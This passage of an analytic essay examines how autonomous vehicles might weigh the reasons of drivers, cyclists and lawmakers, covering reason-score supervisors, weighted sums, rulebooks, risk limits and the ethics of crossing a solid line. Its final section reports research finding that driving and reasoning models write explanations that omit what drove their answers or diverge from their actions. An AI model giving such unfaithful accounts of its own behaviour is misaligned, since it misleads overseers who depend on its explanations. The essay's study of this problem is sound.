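The number *e* is about 2.718, so with a constant of 0.2, each additional metre or second lowers the score by about 18% of its current value. The cyclist's overall score is the distance score multiplied by the comfort score, so a car that is too close and stays too long scores lower than it would with only one of these faults.

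The table corrects the formula for the cyclist's distance score. The paper on the supervisor has the subtraction the wrong way round, so the score would rise as the car gets closer, reaching about 3.3 at 2 metres on a scale that is supposed to end at 1. The formula is correct in a companion paper by Suryana and colleagues on scoring whole trajectories, and Suryana's dissertation contains both versions. In the reported simulation, scores fell when the car passed close to the cyclist, which suggests that only the printed formula is wrong.

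The supervisor recalculates the scores at every time step and compares them with a threshold of 0.7 for all three parties. If any party's score drops below the threshold, the supervisor triggers a search for a new path. The planner normally gives forbidden areas a very high penalty, much as it does obstacles. After a trigger, it can temporarily lower that penalty so that its search includes paths across the line.

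### What the constants decide

With these constants, each score reaches 0.7 about 1.8 metres or seconds past its limit. The driver's score reaches that level after about 11.8 seconds of close following, and the cyclist's comfort score after about 6.8 seconds. The table below shows what other thresholds would mean for each score separately.

| Threshold | Driver's time score falls below it after | Cyclist's comfort score falls below it after | Cyclist's distance score falls below it within | Compliance score falls below it beyond |
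|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 s | 5.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.5 m over the line |
| 0.7 | 11.8 s | 6.8 s | 6.2 m | 1.8 m over the line |
| 0.5 | 13.5 s | 8.5 s | 4.5 m | 3.5 m over the line |

The most surprising result is in the last column, where a car whose centre is 1.75 metres over the line still scores 0.70 for compliance. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide in the companion paper's version of the scenario, so this car is in the middle of the oncoming lane. The policymaker's score would therefore not trigger a new plan even if the whole car were on the wrong side of the road.

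The formula also does not include how long the car stays in the wrong lane. It depends only on distance, so a car that drove a kilometre in that lane would score the same at every moment as one that spent two seconds there. Yet Suryana and colleagues justify the formula partly by the experts' preference for a car that overtakes gently and returns to its lane promptly. The scores for the driver and the cyclist do include time, and they get worse the longer the car follows the cyclist.

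The shared constant of 0.2 sets a trade-off between compliance and waiting time, even though it looks neutral. One metre across the line lowers the policymaker's score by the same proportion as one extra second of waiting lowers the driver's. If the constant for compliance were 1, the score would fall to 0.7 only 36 centimetres over the line, and almost any useful overtaking manoeuvre would fail. An engineer could make that change in a moment, and a car that had seemed willing to break traffic law would then seem to follow it strictly.

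A common threshold also affects different reasons unequally. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the driver wait only three seconds longer, but increases the permitted crossing from half a metre to the full width of the lane. Suryana and colleagues discuss the choice of threshold mainly as an engineering problem. If it is too low, the car responds late, and if it is too high, the planner wastes computing power on constant replanning. They add that the car's speed and position when replanning is triggered affect whether a new path is feasible.

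Suryana and colleagues based the limits partly on Oskina's field experiment with cyclists and a German study of pushy driving. The shape of the curves has much less support. The researchers chose exponential decay because it is easy to compute and because Tversky and Kahneman found that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. That finding is about probabilities, so it is weak evidence for how a cyclist's unease changes when a car moves from 8 metres away to 7.

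Suryana is more candid in his dissertation, where he says he chose the curves for conceptual clarity and proposes experiments combining behavioural, physiological and subjective measures to find better ones. But no experiment can show how much unease justifies crossing a solid line, and Suryana acknowledges that acceptable thresholds require normative judgement.

### A perfect score for never passing

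The formulas also give a car that stays in its own lane, more than 12 metres behind the cyclist, a score of 1 for everybody indefinitely. This is reasonable for the policymaker and perhaps for the cyclist, but not for the driver, who is supposed to want to arrive quickly. The driver's score stays at 1 however long the car follows at that distance, because the time score measures close following, which is only a rough proxy for delay.

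The scores can also jump. The timers count all the time the car has spent close to the cyclist, and in the companion paper they do not reset when the car drops back. After 30 seconds of close following, the driver's score is about 0.02 at a distance of 11.9 metres and 1 at 12.1 metres. The supervisor could therefore score an impatient driver as fully satisfied after the car falls back only 20 centimetres.

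This creates a difficulty for the framework's formal problem statement, which requires the car to minimise its costs under the strict constraint that every party's score stays at or above its threshold. On a road 7 metres wide, a car cannot pass a cyclist without coming closer than 6.2 metres, so the cyclist's distance score must fall below the threshold of 0.7. The score is 0.27 with a gap of 1.5 metres and 0.37 with a gap of 3 metres. Staying 13 metres behind satisfies the constraint, but the problem statement, taken literally, forbids overtaking, which the supervisor is meant to make possible.

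The simplest fix would be to give the driver a score that depends on lateness and to measure the distance to the cyclist differently when the car is behind than when it is alongside. Eight metres is a plausible limit for following a bicycle, but the road is too narrow for a car to leave that much space alongside one.

### Thirty-five seconds or eighteen

Suryana and colleagues ran the cyclist scenario in simulation with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car approached the cyclist, braked to avoid a collision, sped up as the gap grew and then braked again. It never overtook, and it reached its goal after 35 seconds. The driver's score started to fall at around 10 seconds and was close to zero by the end. The cyclist's score went up and down with the distance but gradually declined, while the policymaker's score stayed at 1.

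With the supervisor, the car spent the first 11 seconds in the same stop-and-go pattern. At 11.5 seconds, the driver's score fell below 0.7 and the supervisor triggered a new plan. The car crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, returned to its own lane and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The scores dipped during the pass, then all returned to 1.

The trigger came slightly earlier than the printed constants allow. With those constants, it could have come no earlier than 11.8 seconds, even if the car had been within 12 metres of the cyclist from the start. The paper does not explain this small difference. Which score falls below the threshold first depends on how the underlying controller drives. For the driver's score to do so, the car must have stayed at least 6.2 metres from the cyclist and spent less than 6.8 seconds within 8 metres. If the controller had followed more closely,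 the cyclist's score would have been the trigger.

The simulation shows that the parts work together. The supervisor can calculate the scores while the car is driving, and the planner can respond to a trigger with a path that the controller can follow. The 17-second saving is less meaningful because it depends on where the goal was placed. If the goal had been further down the road, the car stuck behind the bicycle would have lost more time.

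It is harder to say whether the car responded to anyone's reasons, because a plain timer that lowered the penalty for crossing the line after 11.5 seconds would have produced the same drive. Researchers would have to vary the distance the car keeps to distinguish the supervisor from a timer, since the scores also depend on that distance. They would have to change the reasons themselves to test whether the supervisor tracks them. The scores would stay the same if the passenger were in no hurry, if the cyclist were a child or if the centre line were dashed. An oncoming truck would change the car's behaviour, but only through the planner's ordinary collision avoidance.

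In Veluwenkamp's terms, the driver's score is also closer to a motive than to a normative reason, because Suryana and colleagues model it as impatience. They cite research on frustrated drivers.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds leave out much of what human drivers consider, such as oncoming traffic or poor visibility in hilly terrain. They suggest learning the values from human data and testing the supervisor in less predictable surroundings. Varying one fact at a time in the current scenario would take less work and could be done first.

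### Detecting a conflict without settling it

The trigger signals that the current path may no longer fit somebody's reasons. Suryana and colleagues state that it does not resolve conflicts between values, and that how the planner should choose between alternatives is outside the scope of their study. This is a fair limit for a first design, but the simulated car still made a choice. It crossed the line because the planner had lowered the penalty for doing so.

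That response favours some parties over others. Whoever's score falls, the only adjustment the paper describes is to lower the penalty for entering forbidden areas, which gives the policymaker's reason less weight. If the car is too close to the cyclist, it could legally drop back, but a lower penalty for crossing the line encourages it to overtake instead.

The demonstration also fits poorly with the guideline from the expert interviews that breaking the rules must serve more than the occupants' convenience. In the simulation, the driver's impatience triggered the illegal manoeuvre. The cyclist may have been glad to see the car go, but the supervisor did not require that.

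The trigger rule also creates a difficulty halfway through the pass, because any score below 0.7 immediately starts a new round of planning. When the car is alongside the bicycle, the cyclist's score is far below that, so the supervisor should request another path at about the worst moment. The paper reports the dip in the scores but not how the supervisor responded. Suryana's dissertation calls for a careful analysis of whether the controller remains stable under repeated interventions. A usable version would at least have to distinguish a brief dip that is unavoidable during the manoeuvre from a lasting problem. One way is to average the scores over the whole manoeuvre, as the companion paper does to rank candidate trajectories.

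### Is it better to keep the reasons separate?

The main argument for the supervisor is that engineers can add it to a car without major changes to the planner or controller. Suryana and colleagues say it can assess paths from any planning method. It also uses less computing power because it triggers replanning only when a score is too low. They contrast the supervisor with multi-policy decision-making, in which the car continuously evaluates several ways of driving. That method makes finer distinctions, and they see the supervisor as a complement to it.

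These advantages matter to a manufacturer that has spent years on its planner, but an added layer can use only the information that the rest of the software supplies. The supervisor infers the cyclist's unease from distances and times, and if the perception software does not recognise a nervous glance over the shoulder, no later formula can respond to it. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation makes much the same point, that tracking has to operate across all components, from perception to control. The dissertation also suggests comparing the supervisor, in identical scenarios, with planners that contain human reasons as objectives or constraints. Until somebody does this, we cannot tell how much driving quality a manufacturer gives up for the convenience of a separate layer.

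The other argument is that the scores make the car's behaviour explainable. If a police officer asks why the car crossed a solid line, its owner can check the record and answer that the driver's score had dropped below 0.7 after nearly 12 seconds behind a bicycle. That answer is far more informative than a list of weights, and it correctly gives the trigger for the new plan. An engineer could use such records to find out whether the car breaks rules mostly for cyclists or for its passengers.

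The officer might then ask why 12 seconds behind a bicycle justifies crossing a solid line. That justification is not in the record and would have to come from the people who chose the constants and decided to lower the penalty. Suryana acknowledges that the dissertation examines tracing only in its evaluations and does not build it into the control software. After a collision in the oncoming lane, investigators could read the 0.7 in the car's log, but they would have to look elsewhere to find out who chose it.

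## How should the vehicle choose when reasons conflict?

The supervisor can request a new path, but the car still needs a way to choose one. Suppose the planner can squeeze past the cyclist, pass with plenty of room or stay behind. No option is best for everybody. Engineers can weight each person's reasons and add up the scores. They can also rank the reasons so that some always come first, or reject every path above a certain risk and compare the rest.

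### Adding up the scores

The companion paper by Suryana and colleagues uses weights. It scores whole trajectories, meaning paths with a time attached to each point, in five steps:

1. Calculate each reason score at every time step, with formulas like the supervisor's.
2. Average each score over the whole trajectory.
3. If a person has several reasons, combine their averages using weights that add up to 1.
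4. Multiply each person's result by a weight for that person, and add up the results. These weights also add up to 1.
5. Multiply the total by a "balance function", which lowers the score when people have very unequal weights.

In symbols,

score = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the results for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, the w's are their weights, and B is the balance function. Each person has only one reason in the demonstration, so the third step makes no difference there.

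The simulated car is behind a bicycle doing 5 km/h, on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. It can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weight given to each of the three people considered, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues describe the highest-scoring option as prioritising the driver and showing limited concern for the other two.

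The car would instead pass with the largest gap if the cyclist had enough weight, or stay behind if the policymaker did. Small changes in the weights can switch it from one option to another. The invented averages below, which leave out the balance function, show how this happens.

| Option | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
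| Large gap | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

If the cyclist's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and the policymaker's falls by the same amount, the car still chooses the small gap. At 0.41, it chooses the large gap. For the car to stay behind, the policymaker would need about 79% of the weight, with the other two sharing the rest equally.

Any weighted sum has switching points like these, because the weights can change gradually while the car has to pick one option. Near a switching point, the two options have almost identical totals but noticeably different effects on the cyclist. A designer would have to explain why the cyclist's weight is 0.41 rather than 0.40, and I doubt that any interview or survey could justify such precision.

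Suryana and colleagues also suggest working backwards from the trajectory a car chose to the weights that could have produced it. Regulators could then check a manufacturer's priorities without seeing its source code. However, a single choice only narrows the weights to a range. In the example, if the driver's weight is a third, passing with a small gap is compatible with any weight for the cyclist from 0 to 0.40.

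### Why the closest pass won

A likely cause is the averaging, because a close pass is brief. A car doing 30 km/h gains about 7 metres a second on this bicycle, so it is within 8 metres of the cyclist for only 2.3 seconds. Even if the cyclist's score were zero throughout, the average over a 20-second drive could still be 0.89. With a weight of one third, this lowers the total by less than 0.04.

Following lowers the total score much more because it lasts longer. If a car has already spent 12 seconds within 12 metres of the bicycle and stays there for another 20, the driver's score averages about 0.16 over those 20 seconds, which takes 0.28 off the total. The averaging helps explain why overtaking beat staying behind.

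This only partly explains why the small gap beat the large one. The shape of the score curves matters more. Suppose the car is alongside the bicycle, 3 metres from the cyclist and half a metre over the centre line. If it moves another metre away, the cyclist's score rises from 0.37 to 0.45, while the policymaker's falls from 0.90 to 0.74. The policymaker's score falls by twice as much as the cyclist's rises, so with equal weights the extra room lowers the total even at that single moment.

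This happens because the cyclist's score starts to fall at 8 metres. By the time the car is alongside, the score has already lost most of its value, so a little more or less room hardly affects it. The score therefore barely distinguishes a frightening pass from a collision. A car that touched the cyclist would still get a distance score of 0.20, compared with 0.27 at a gap of 1.5 metres, although the planner's ordinary collision avoidance should prevent contact.

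Faster decay alone would not solve the problem. If the constant in the cyclist's formula were 1 instead of 0.2, the extra metre would raise the score by only 0.01. A separate, shorter limit for passing would help here too. With a limit of 2 metres and a constant of 1, the distance score would be 1 at a gap of 3 metres and 0.37 at a gap of 1 metre.

Engineers could also score how well a drive goes for the cyclist by its worst moment, so that a long quiet stretch could not make up for a close pass. In his dissertation, Suryana notes that designers may replace the uniform average with other methods, depending on their requirements or normative assumptions. Choosing how to combine the moments is an ethical decision, even before anyone sets a weight.

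The low score for staying behind also depends on how closely the car follows. A fifth option, staying more than 12 metres back, would have scored 1 for everyone and beaten all the overtakes, whatever the weights. The simulation shows that the method can rank trajectories, but is poor evidence that passing a cyclist closely serves human reasons better than waiting.

### The balance function

Suryana and colleagues added the balance function to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. It compares the actual weights with an ideal set, typically equal weights, and is the product of two parts:

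B = (1 − D) × M

D is the root-mean-square difference between people's actual and ideal weights, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights. M is the smallest ratio of an actual weight to its ideal. With equal weights, B is 1. If anyone's weight is zero, M and B are both zero.

For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the paper gives B as 0.487. The printed formula gives a different answer:

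- D = 0.189 / 0.577 = 0.327
- M = 0.2 / 0.333 = 0.6
- B = (1 − 0.327) × 0.6 = 0.404

Leaving out the division by 0.577 gives 0.487, so the formula or the calculation probably contains a mistake. Suryana's dissertation repeats the formula and the figure.

Neither the slip nor the balance function, B, affects which trajectory scores highest. B depends only on the weights, so for given weights it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. If a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 0.001, B would make all the scores low without changing their order, and the car would choose almost exactly as if the cyclist did not exist.

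When one person has zero weight, the method multiplies every score by zero and cannot choose. This is the only reason Suryana and colleagues report no clear preference in these cases. They also suggest that a designer who wants strict obedience to the law may sometimes have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. With the weights fixed, however, adjusting the balance function cannot change the choice unless it produces another zero.

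The function could still be useful for comparing sets of weights. For instance, a regulator could refuse to approve any car with a B below 0.5, though a minimum weight for each person would be simpler. Neither requirement would guarantee that the car gives the cyclist enough room, since perfectly balanced weights still led to the smallest gap.

### Putting the reasons in order

With a weighted sum, enough convenience can outweigh almost anything. Many people think some duties should not be outweighed this way, and engineers have tried to build that idea into cars. In an early case, a 2016 paper on ethical considerations in vehicle control, Sarah Thornton, Christian Gerdes and colleagues used ethical constraints in a controller. Suryana cites the paper as an example of planning based on deontology, the view that some duties bind us whatever the consequences.

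A strict priority order does something similar without making any rule absolute. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For example, a speed limit rule can count the seconds a car spends above the limit, because a car that has to speed should still do so as briefly as possible.

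A rulebook is a ranked set of such rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

Censi and colleagues tested two priority orders in a simple case where their car had to get round a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When lane keeping ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close.

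The cyclist case also needs a rule about delay. Suppose clearance means keeping a fixed minimum distance from the bicycle, and the car can comply by staying far enough behind.

| Order of the rules, highest first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Clearance, lane keeping, delay | Stays behind |
| Lane keeping, clearance, delay | Stays behind |
| Clearance, delay, lane keeping | Passes wide, over the line |
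| Lane keeping, delay, clearance | Squeezes past inside its lane |

If delay ranks last, the car never passes, however long the queue behind it. If delay ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the line to save even a second. No ranking makes the car wait a minute and then pass, as many drivers would. An engineer could produce this behaviour with a delay rule that ignores the first minute, but would then have to justify choosing one minute.

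In the test with the stationary vehicle, the highest rule was to avoid getting blocked, so the car had to go round it. Whether a slow bicycle also counts as a blockage depends on how "blocked" is defined. A car following the bicycle is still moving, but the drivers behind the car might consider it blocked.

Rulebooks do not have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues want the shared specification to be minimal, so that developers can rank more rules, add new ones at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank, for example into a weighted sum. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare cases, such as one against scaring farm animals.

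### When the top rule always applies

A strict order works well if the top rules usually leave the choice to the rules below them. But if the top rule is to minimise the chance of hurting anyone, the car would stay behind the bicycle for ever, because every overtake adds some risk, and the lower rules would never affect its choice. The guideline from the expert interviews that puts safety first has this problem if we read it as a strict order.

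Censi and colleagues' rule for clearance avoids the difficulty by ignoring any clearance beyond a threshold. The violation is the required distance minus the actual distance, or zero if the car leaves enough room. Two paths that both leave enough room are tied, so the next rule can decide between them. But if the required distance is 1.5 metres, a path that is one centimetre short ranks below any path that complies, even one that takes an hour longer. Choosing the required distance therefore involves the same trade-off between safety and time that the strict order was supposed to rule out.

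They suggest learning such distances from data, so that cars can adapt to the local driving culture while the safety rules still take priority. This is reasonable for comfort, but in a city where drivers habitually pass too close, cars would learn to do the same unless a higher rule prevented it.

The order of the highest-ranked rules can also produce surprising results. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the planner could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in the second order,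 which is a good reason not to let them choose the order alone.

A later proposal bases the order on American law. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, whose co-authors include Gerdes, put three rules in this order:

1. Maintain the duty of care to every road user.
2. Actively avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

The duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. It does not forbid every tiny risk, so it is more workable as a top rule than minimising risk. Engineers still have to turn it into margins, such as a minimum distance from a cyclist. The order of the rules allows a car to leave its lane to avoid a collision if this endangers nobody else. In the original cyclist case, the car waits because staying a safe distance behind satisfies all three rules.

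### Limiting the risk

Engineers can set a level of risk above which a path is unacceptable, instead of putting risk at the top of a list. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine such a limit with a weighted sum. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimate of harm uses the speed, mass and angle of the vehicles and the point of impact, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and unprotected people such as cyclists. They deliberately leave out age and gender.

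The planner samples many trajectories and calculates the risk to each person. For possible collisions between the same two road users, it takes the highest risk at any moment, so a long safe stretch does not offset a brief danger. It then discards the trajectories above the maximum acceptable risk and chooses, from the rest, the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress. If no trajectory meets the requirements, it chooses by risk alone.

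Under a hypothetical risk limit of 10 in a million, the car could overtake the cyclist when the view is clear but not near a hidden bend. With a clear view, the chance of a collision might be 1 in 200,000 and the harm 0.8, which gives a risk of 4 in a million. Near the bend, the chance might be 1 in 10,000, which with the same harm gives a risk of 80 in a million. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their limit with a similar example, in which the car stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking is too risky.

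This solves the problem of the top rule that always applies, since a small risk no longer excludes a path. It also makes the car sensitive to the danger that the solid line marks. But the cost function has no separate term for obeying the law, so on an empty road with a clear view the line itself might not affect the car's choice at all. The limit also applies to each manoeuvre separately, so a car could overtake ten bicycles, each time just below the limit, and impose far more risk in total than a car that overtakes once.

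Below the limit, the planner has to decide how to distribute the remaining risk. Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles:

- The *Bayes principle* lowers the average risk to everyone.
- The *equality principle* lowers the differences between people's risks.
- The *maximin principle* lowers the greatest possible harm, however unlikely it is.
- The *responsibility principle* gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to cause the danger, though never zero weight.

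The researchers compared their ethical planner with one that considers only its own car's risk, using 2,000 simulated scenarios. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner significantly lowered the risks to people outside the car, especially vulnerable road users such as cyclists, while the risk to the car's occupants was similar. The simulated accidents mostly confirmed this, but the difference was less clear for vulnerable road users. The researchers attributed this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in their risk model.

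Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the approach in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some of the principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Suryana adds that critics find it unclear how the researchers chose the principles and how they resolve conflicts between them.

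The published formulas can produce such a conflict. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 4 in a million and the passenger's is 1 in a million. If the passenger's risk rises to 2 in a million and the cyclist's stays the same, the average risk rises by 0.5 in a million, but the difference between the two risks falls by 1 in a million. With the principles weighted equally, as in the simulations, the cost falls, so the planner would count the change as an improvement even though it endangers the passenger and benefits no one. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and it is a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Giving equality a lower weight would prevent it in this case, but someone would have to choose that weight.

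In *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge accept that combining several ethical theories will create conflicts. They argue that a mix can avoid the unfair results of relying on one theory, and that people can settle the conflicts through trade-offs, hierarchies or weights. This is a fair defence of mixing principles, but those are the same methods we started with.

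Their model also separates critical situations, in which someone would need medical attention, from ordinary driving. In a critical situation only human life counts, and the car doesn't have to follow traffic law strictly. Their example is crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist. That situation is critical if the car would otherwise hit the cyclist, but the Tesla could stay behind the bicycle without hurting anyone.

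Other researchers have asked whose estimate of risk the car should use. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports 683 simulated scenarios in which the car minimised the risk from its own perspective, from that of the other road users, or from the average of the two. Compared with using only the car's perspective, using the average lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to the car by about 7.5% to 8.7%. Using only the other road users' perspective gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

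With the average, the car also merged into a small gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they could not. A cyclist who cannot see the car behind would presumably get more room for the same reason. But the researchers assigned the other road users' uncertainty by hand, and nobody in the simulation reacted to the car. The method also measures the expected severity of a collision, so it captures the danger to the cyclist better than it captures the stress of having a car close behind.

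### Who may set the weights and the order?

All three methods require someone to choose the numbers or the ranking, and most of the researchers do not want to do it themselves. Suryana and colleagues do not prescribe weights. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus that includes all road users, but they also think it is important for users to have some choice. Those two aims conflict if "users" means the people in the car, because a passenger who chose a higher risk limit would also be choosing it for the cyclist.

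Censi and colleagues say that national or global regulation should set the rules and priorities on safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then decide the details. This division seems right, because reasonable people disagree about how to rank law, time and safety.

Public preferences are still only one input. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Hölzer (2025) writes in *Enter Technico* that they tell readers "we the people" have to decide whom the cars should save. Poszler and colleagues warn against adopting survey results blindly, since people's preferences may not be right. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to sacrifice people who were old, overweight or homeless, which European guidance would not permit.

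A public debate about whether the weight given to the cyclist should be 0.40 or 0.41 would also be pointless, because the number means nothing without the curves and the averaging, and an engineer could reverse its effect by changing either. It would make more sense to ask the public and the legislature about concrete behaviour, such as how much room a cyclist should get or how long a queue may grow before the car responds. Engineers could then choose weights that produce the agreed behaviour, and testers could check it without knowing the weights.

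### May a car be designed to break the law?

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue that automated vehicles should sometimes break traffic rules for safety. They discuss exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement. Human drivers already use discretion in such situations, for example by going through a red light to let an ambulance pass. Nobody can write explicit rules for every situation in advance, so a car that always obeys the rules may be less safe than it could be. Reed and colleagues propose that governments, with input from citizens, define the goal functions that determine when breaking a rule reduces the overall risk.

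D'Amato and colleagues argue for strict compliance with the traffic code outside emergencies. They see no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous rule just because human drivers routinely do. They also point out that if cars obey the code, policymakers can change how they drive by changing it, which gives policymakers more influence than they have over human drivers. A car that makes its own exceptions tracks the legislature's reasons less closely.

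American appeal courts have accepted necessity as a defence for speeding when the driver was avoiding harm to people, and one judge wrote that citizens need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". D'Amato and colleagues and Reed and colleagues would therefore both let a car cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone, but they differ over how much danger justifies it. D'Amato and colleagues require something like an emergency, whereas Reed and colleagues would let the car compare the risks of obeying and disobeying the rule, and break it if that is safer overall.

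Reed and colleagues acknowledge that most minor offences by human drivers go unnoticed. An automated vehicle records its own speed and position, so the authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute every breach. Other road users also need to predict what the car will do. In one study, automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, possibly because of where and when they stopped. A car will surprise people if it breaks a rule they expect it to obey, or obeys one they expect it to break.

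The case for designing vehicles to break rules is strong when doing so prevents an injury, but much weaker when the Tesla would cross the line to pass the cyclist. Passing might make the road slightly safer if the drivers in the queue would otherwise do something reckless. It might also make the road more dangerous, and the car is poorly equipped to predict which, because it may have no information about why the line is there. The passenger's meeting is not a safety reason, and the passenger's impatience doesn't justify crossing the line.

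Changing the law would be better than letting each manufacturer decide how often to break it. An exception like the British one for slow cyclists could require the driver or the software to be able to see far enough ahead and to leave a minimum gap. Designers could then treat this gap as a fixed requirement, and the cyclist would know what to expect from the car behind. Until the law changes, the Tesla should probably wait and drop back far enough that the cyclist does not feel chased.

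## Do driving models act on reasons or only state them?

If the planner has a setting for following distance, an engineer can increase it to make the Tesla drop back. A learned driving model, which takes in camera images and puts out a path, may have no such setting. What it has learned about cyclists is stored somewhere in billions of numbers, and none of them has to represent how much room a bicycle should get, so engineers may have no score to read or weight to adjust.

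Some of these models also write explanations. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can recommend a manoeuvre and give reasons for it. A vision-language-action model also outputs the car's path. A police officer who asked why the car had crossed a solid line could get an answer in plain English instead of a log of reason scores. However, the log records what triggered the new plan, while a model can learn to write good explanations that have little to do with how it steers.

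### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A common test is to plant a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning omits part of what produced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

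Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. A driving model with this fault might answer yes both when asked whether to pass a cyclist and when asked whether to wait, and give a sensible justification each time.

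In some tests, the written reasoning of reasoning models is more faithful than that of older models, though *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Otherwise it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is worrying for driving models because a network can learn to follow a bicycle from images alone and may not need the text.

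### A car that writes before it steers

The best-documented driving model of this kind is Alpamayo-R1, which the chip company NVIDIA introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model receives camera images and data on the car's recent movement.
2. It writes a short "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to its causes.
3. A second network, the action expert, produces a path for roughly the next six seconds.

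The written reasoning helps. On difficult scenes, the predicted path was off by 0.87 metres on average, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that produced only paths, taking the best of six attempts in each case. But the path-only version still drove reasonably well. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert reads the language model's entire memory of the scene, including the images, and not just the written reasoning. The text can therefore influence the path, but the design doesn't force the path to follow it.

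The training data have a similar weakness. Annotators watch two seconds of recorded driving and list what might matter. They then watch the next six seconds, note what the driver did, and explain it using only items from the list. AI models label most of the clips in much the same way. This order stops annotators from citing events the driver could not have known about, but they still must guess the driver's reasons, which no recording shows. Suryana and colleagues object that a model trained on such data may learn to drive and to explain without learning any connection between the two.

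NVIDIA's researchers measured part of this problem in a small version of the model. They converted each path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and used fixed rules to check whether the text described the same behaviour. A separate AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5.

| Training | Grade for reasoning | Share of answers in which text and path matched |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the examples | 3.1 | 0.62 |
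| Also rewarding good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Also rewarding a match between text and path | 4.5 | 0.85 |

In the second row, the explanations got better while their match with the path got worse, so judging a car by its explanations can be misleading. The third row shows a real improvement, though the researchers had trained the model on much the same check that they used to score it. A match also doesn't show whether the text guides the path or only predicts it.

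Newer versions have kept the written reasoning. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on cars that "explain decisions". Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented in November, is small enough to run inside a car and turns images into a path in under a fifth of a second. To save computing power, it writes reasoning only when needed. Waiting behind a slow bicycle could easily count as routine driving, and then the officer would get no explanation. NVIDIA's AlpaJudge model grades the quality of reasoning, but reasoning can get a good grade without having affected the steering.

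### Editing the explanation

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its path by changing the text and seeing how the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same and replaced the model's reasoning, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any new wording might move the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. The table shows the three models they tested on a common set of recorded drives.

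| Model | Stated direction matched the path | Average shift after a rewritten decision | Average shift after deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 0.67 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m |

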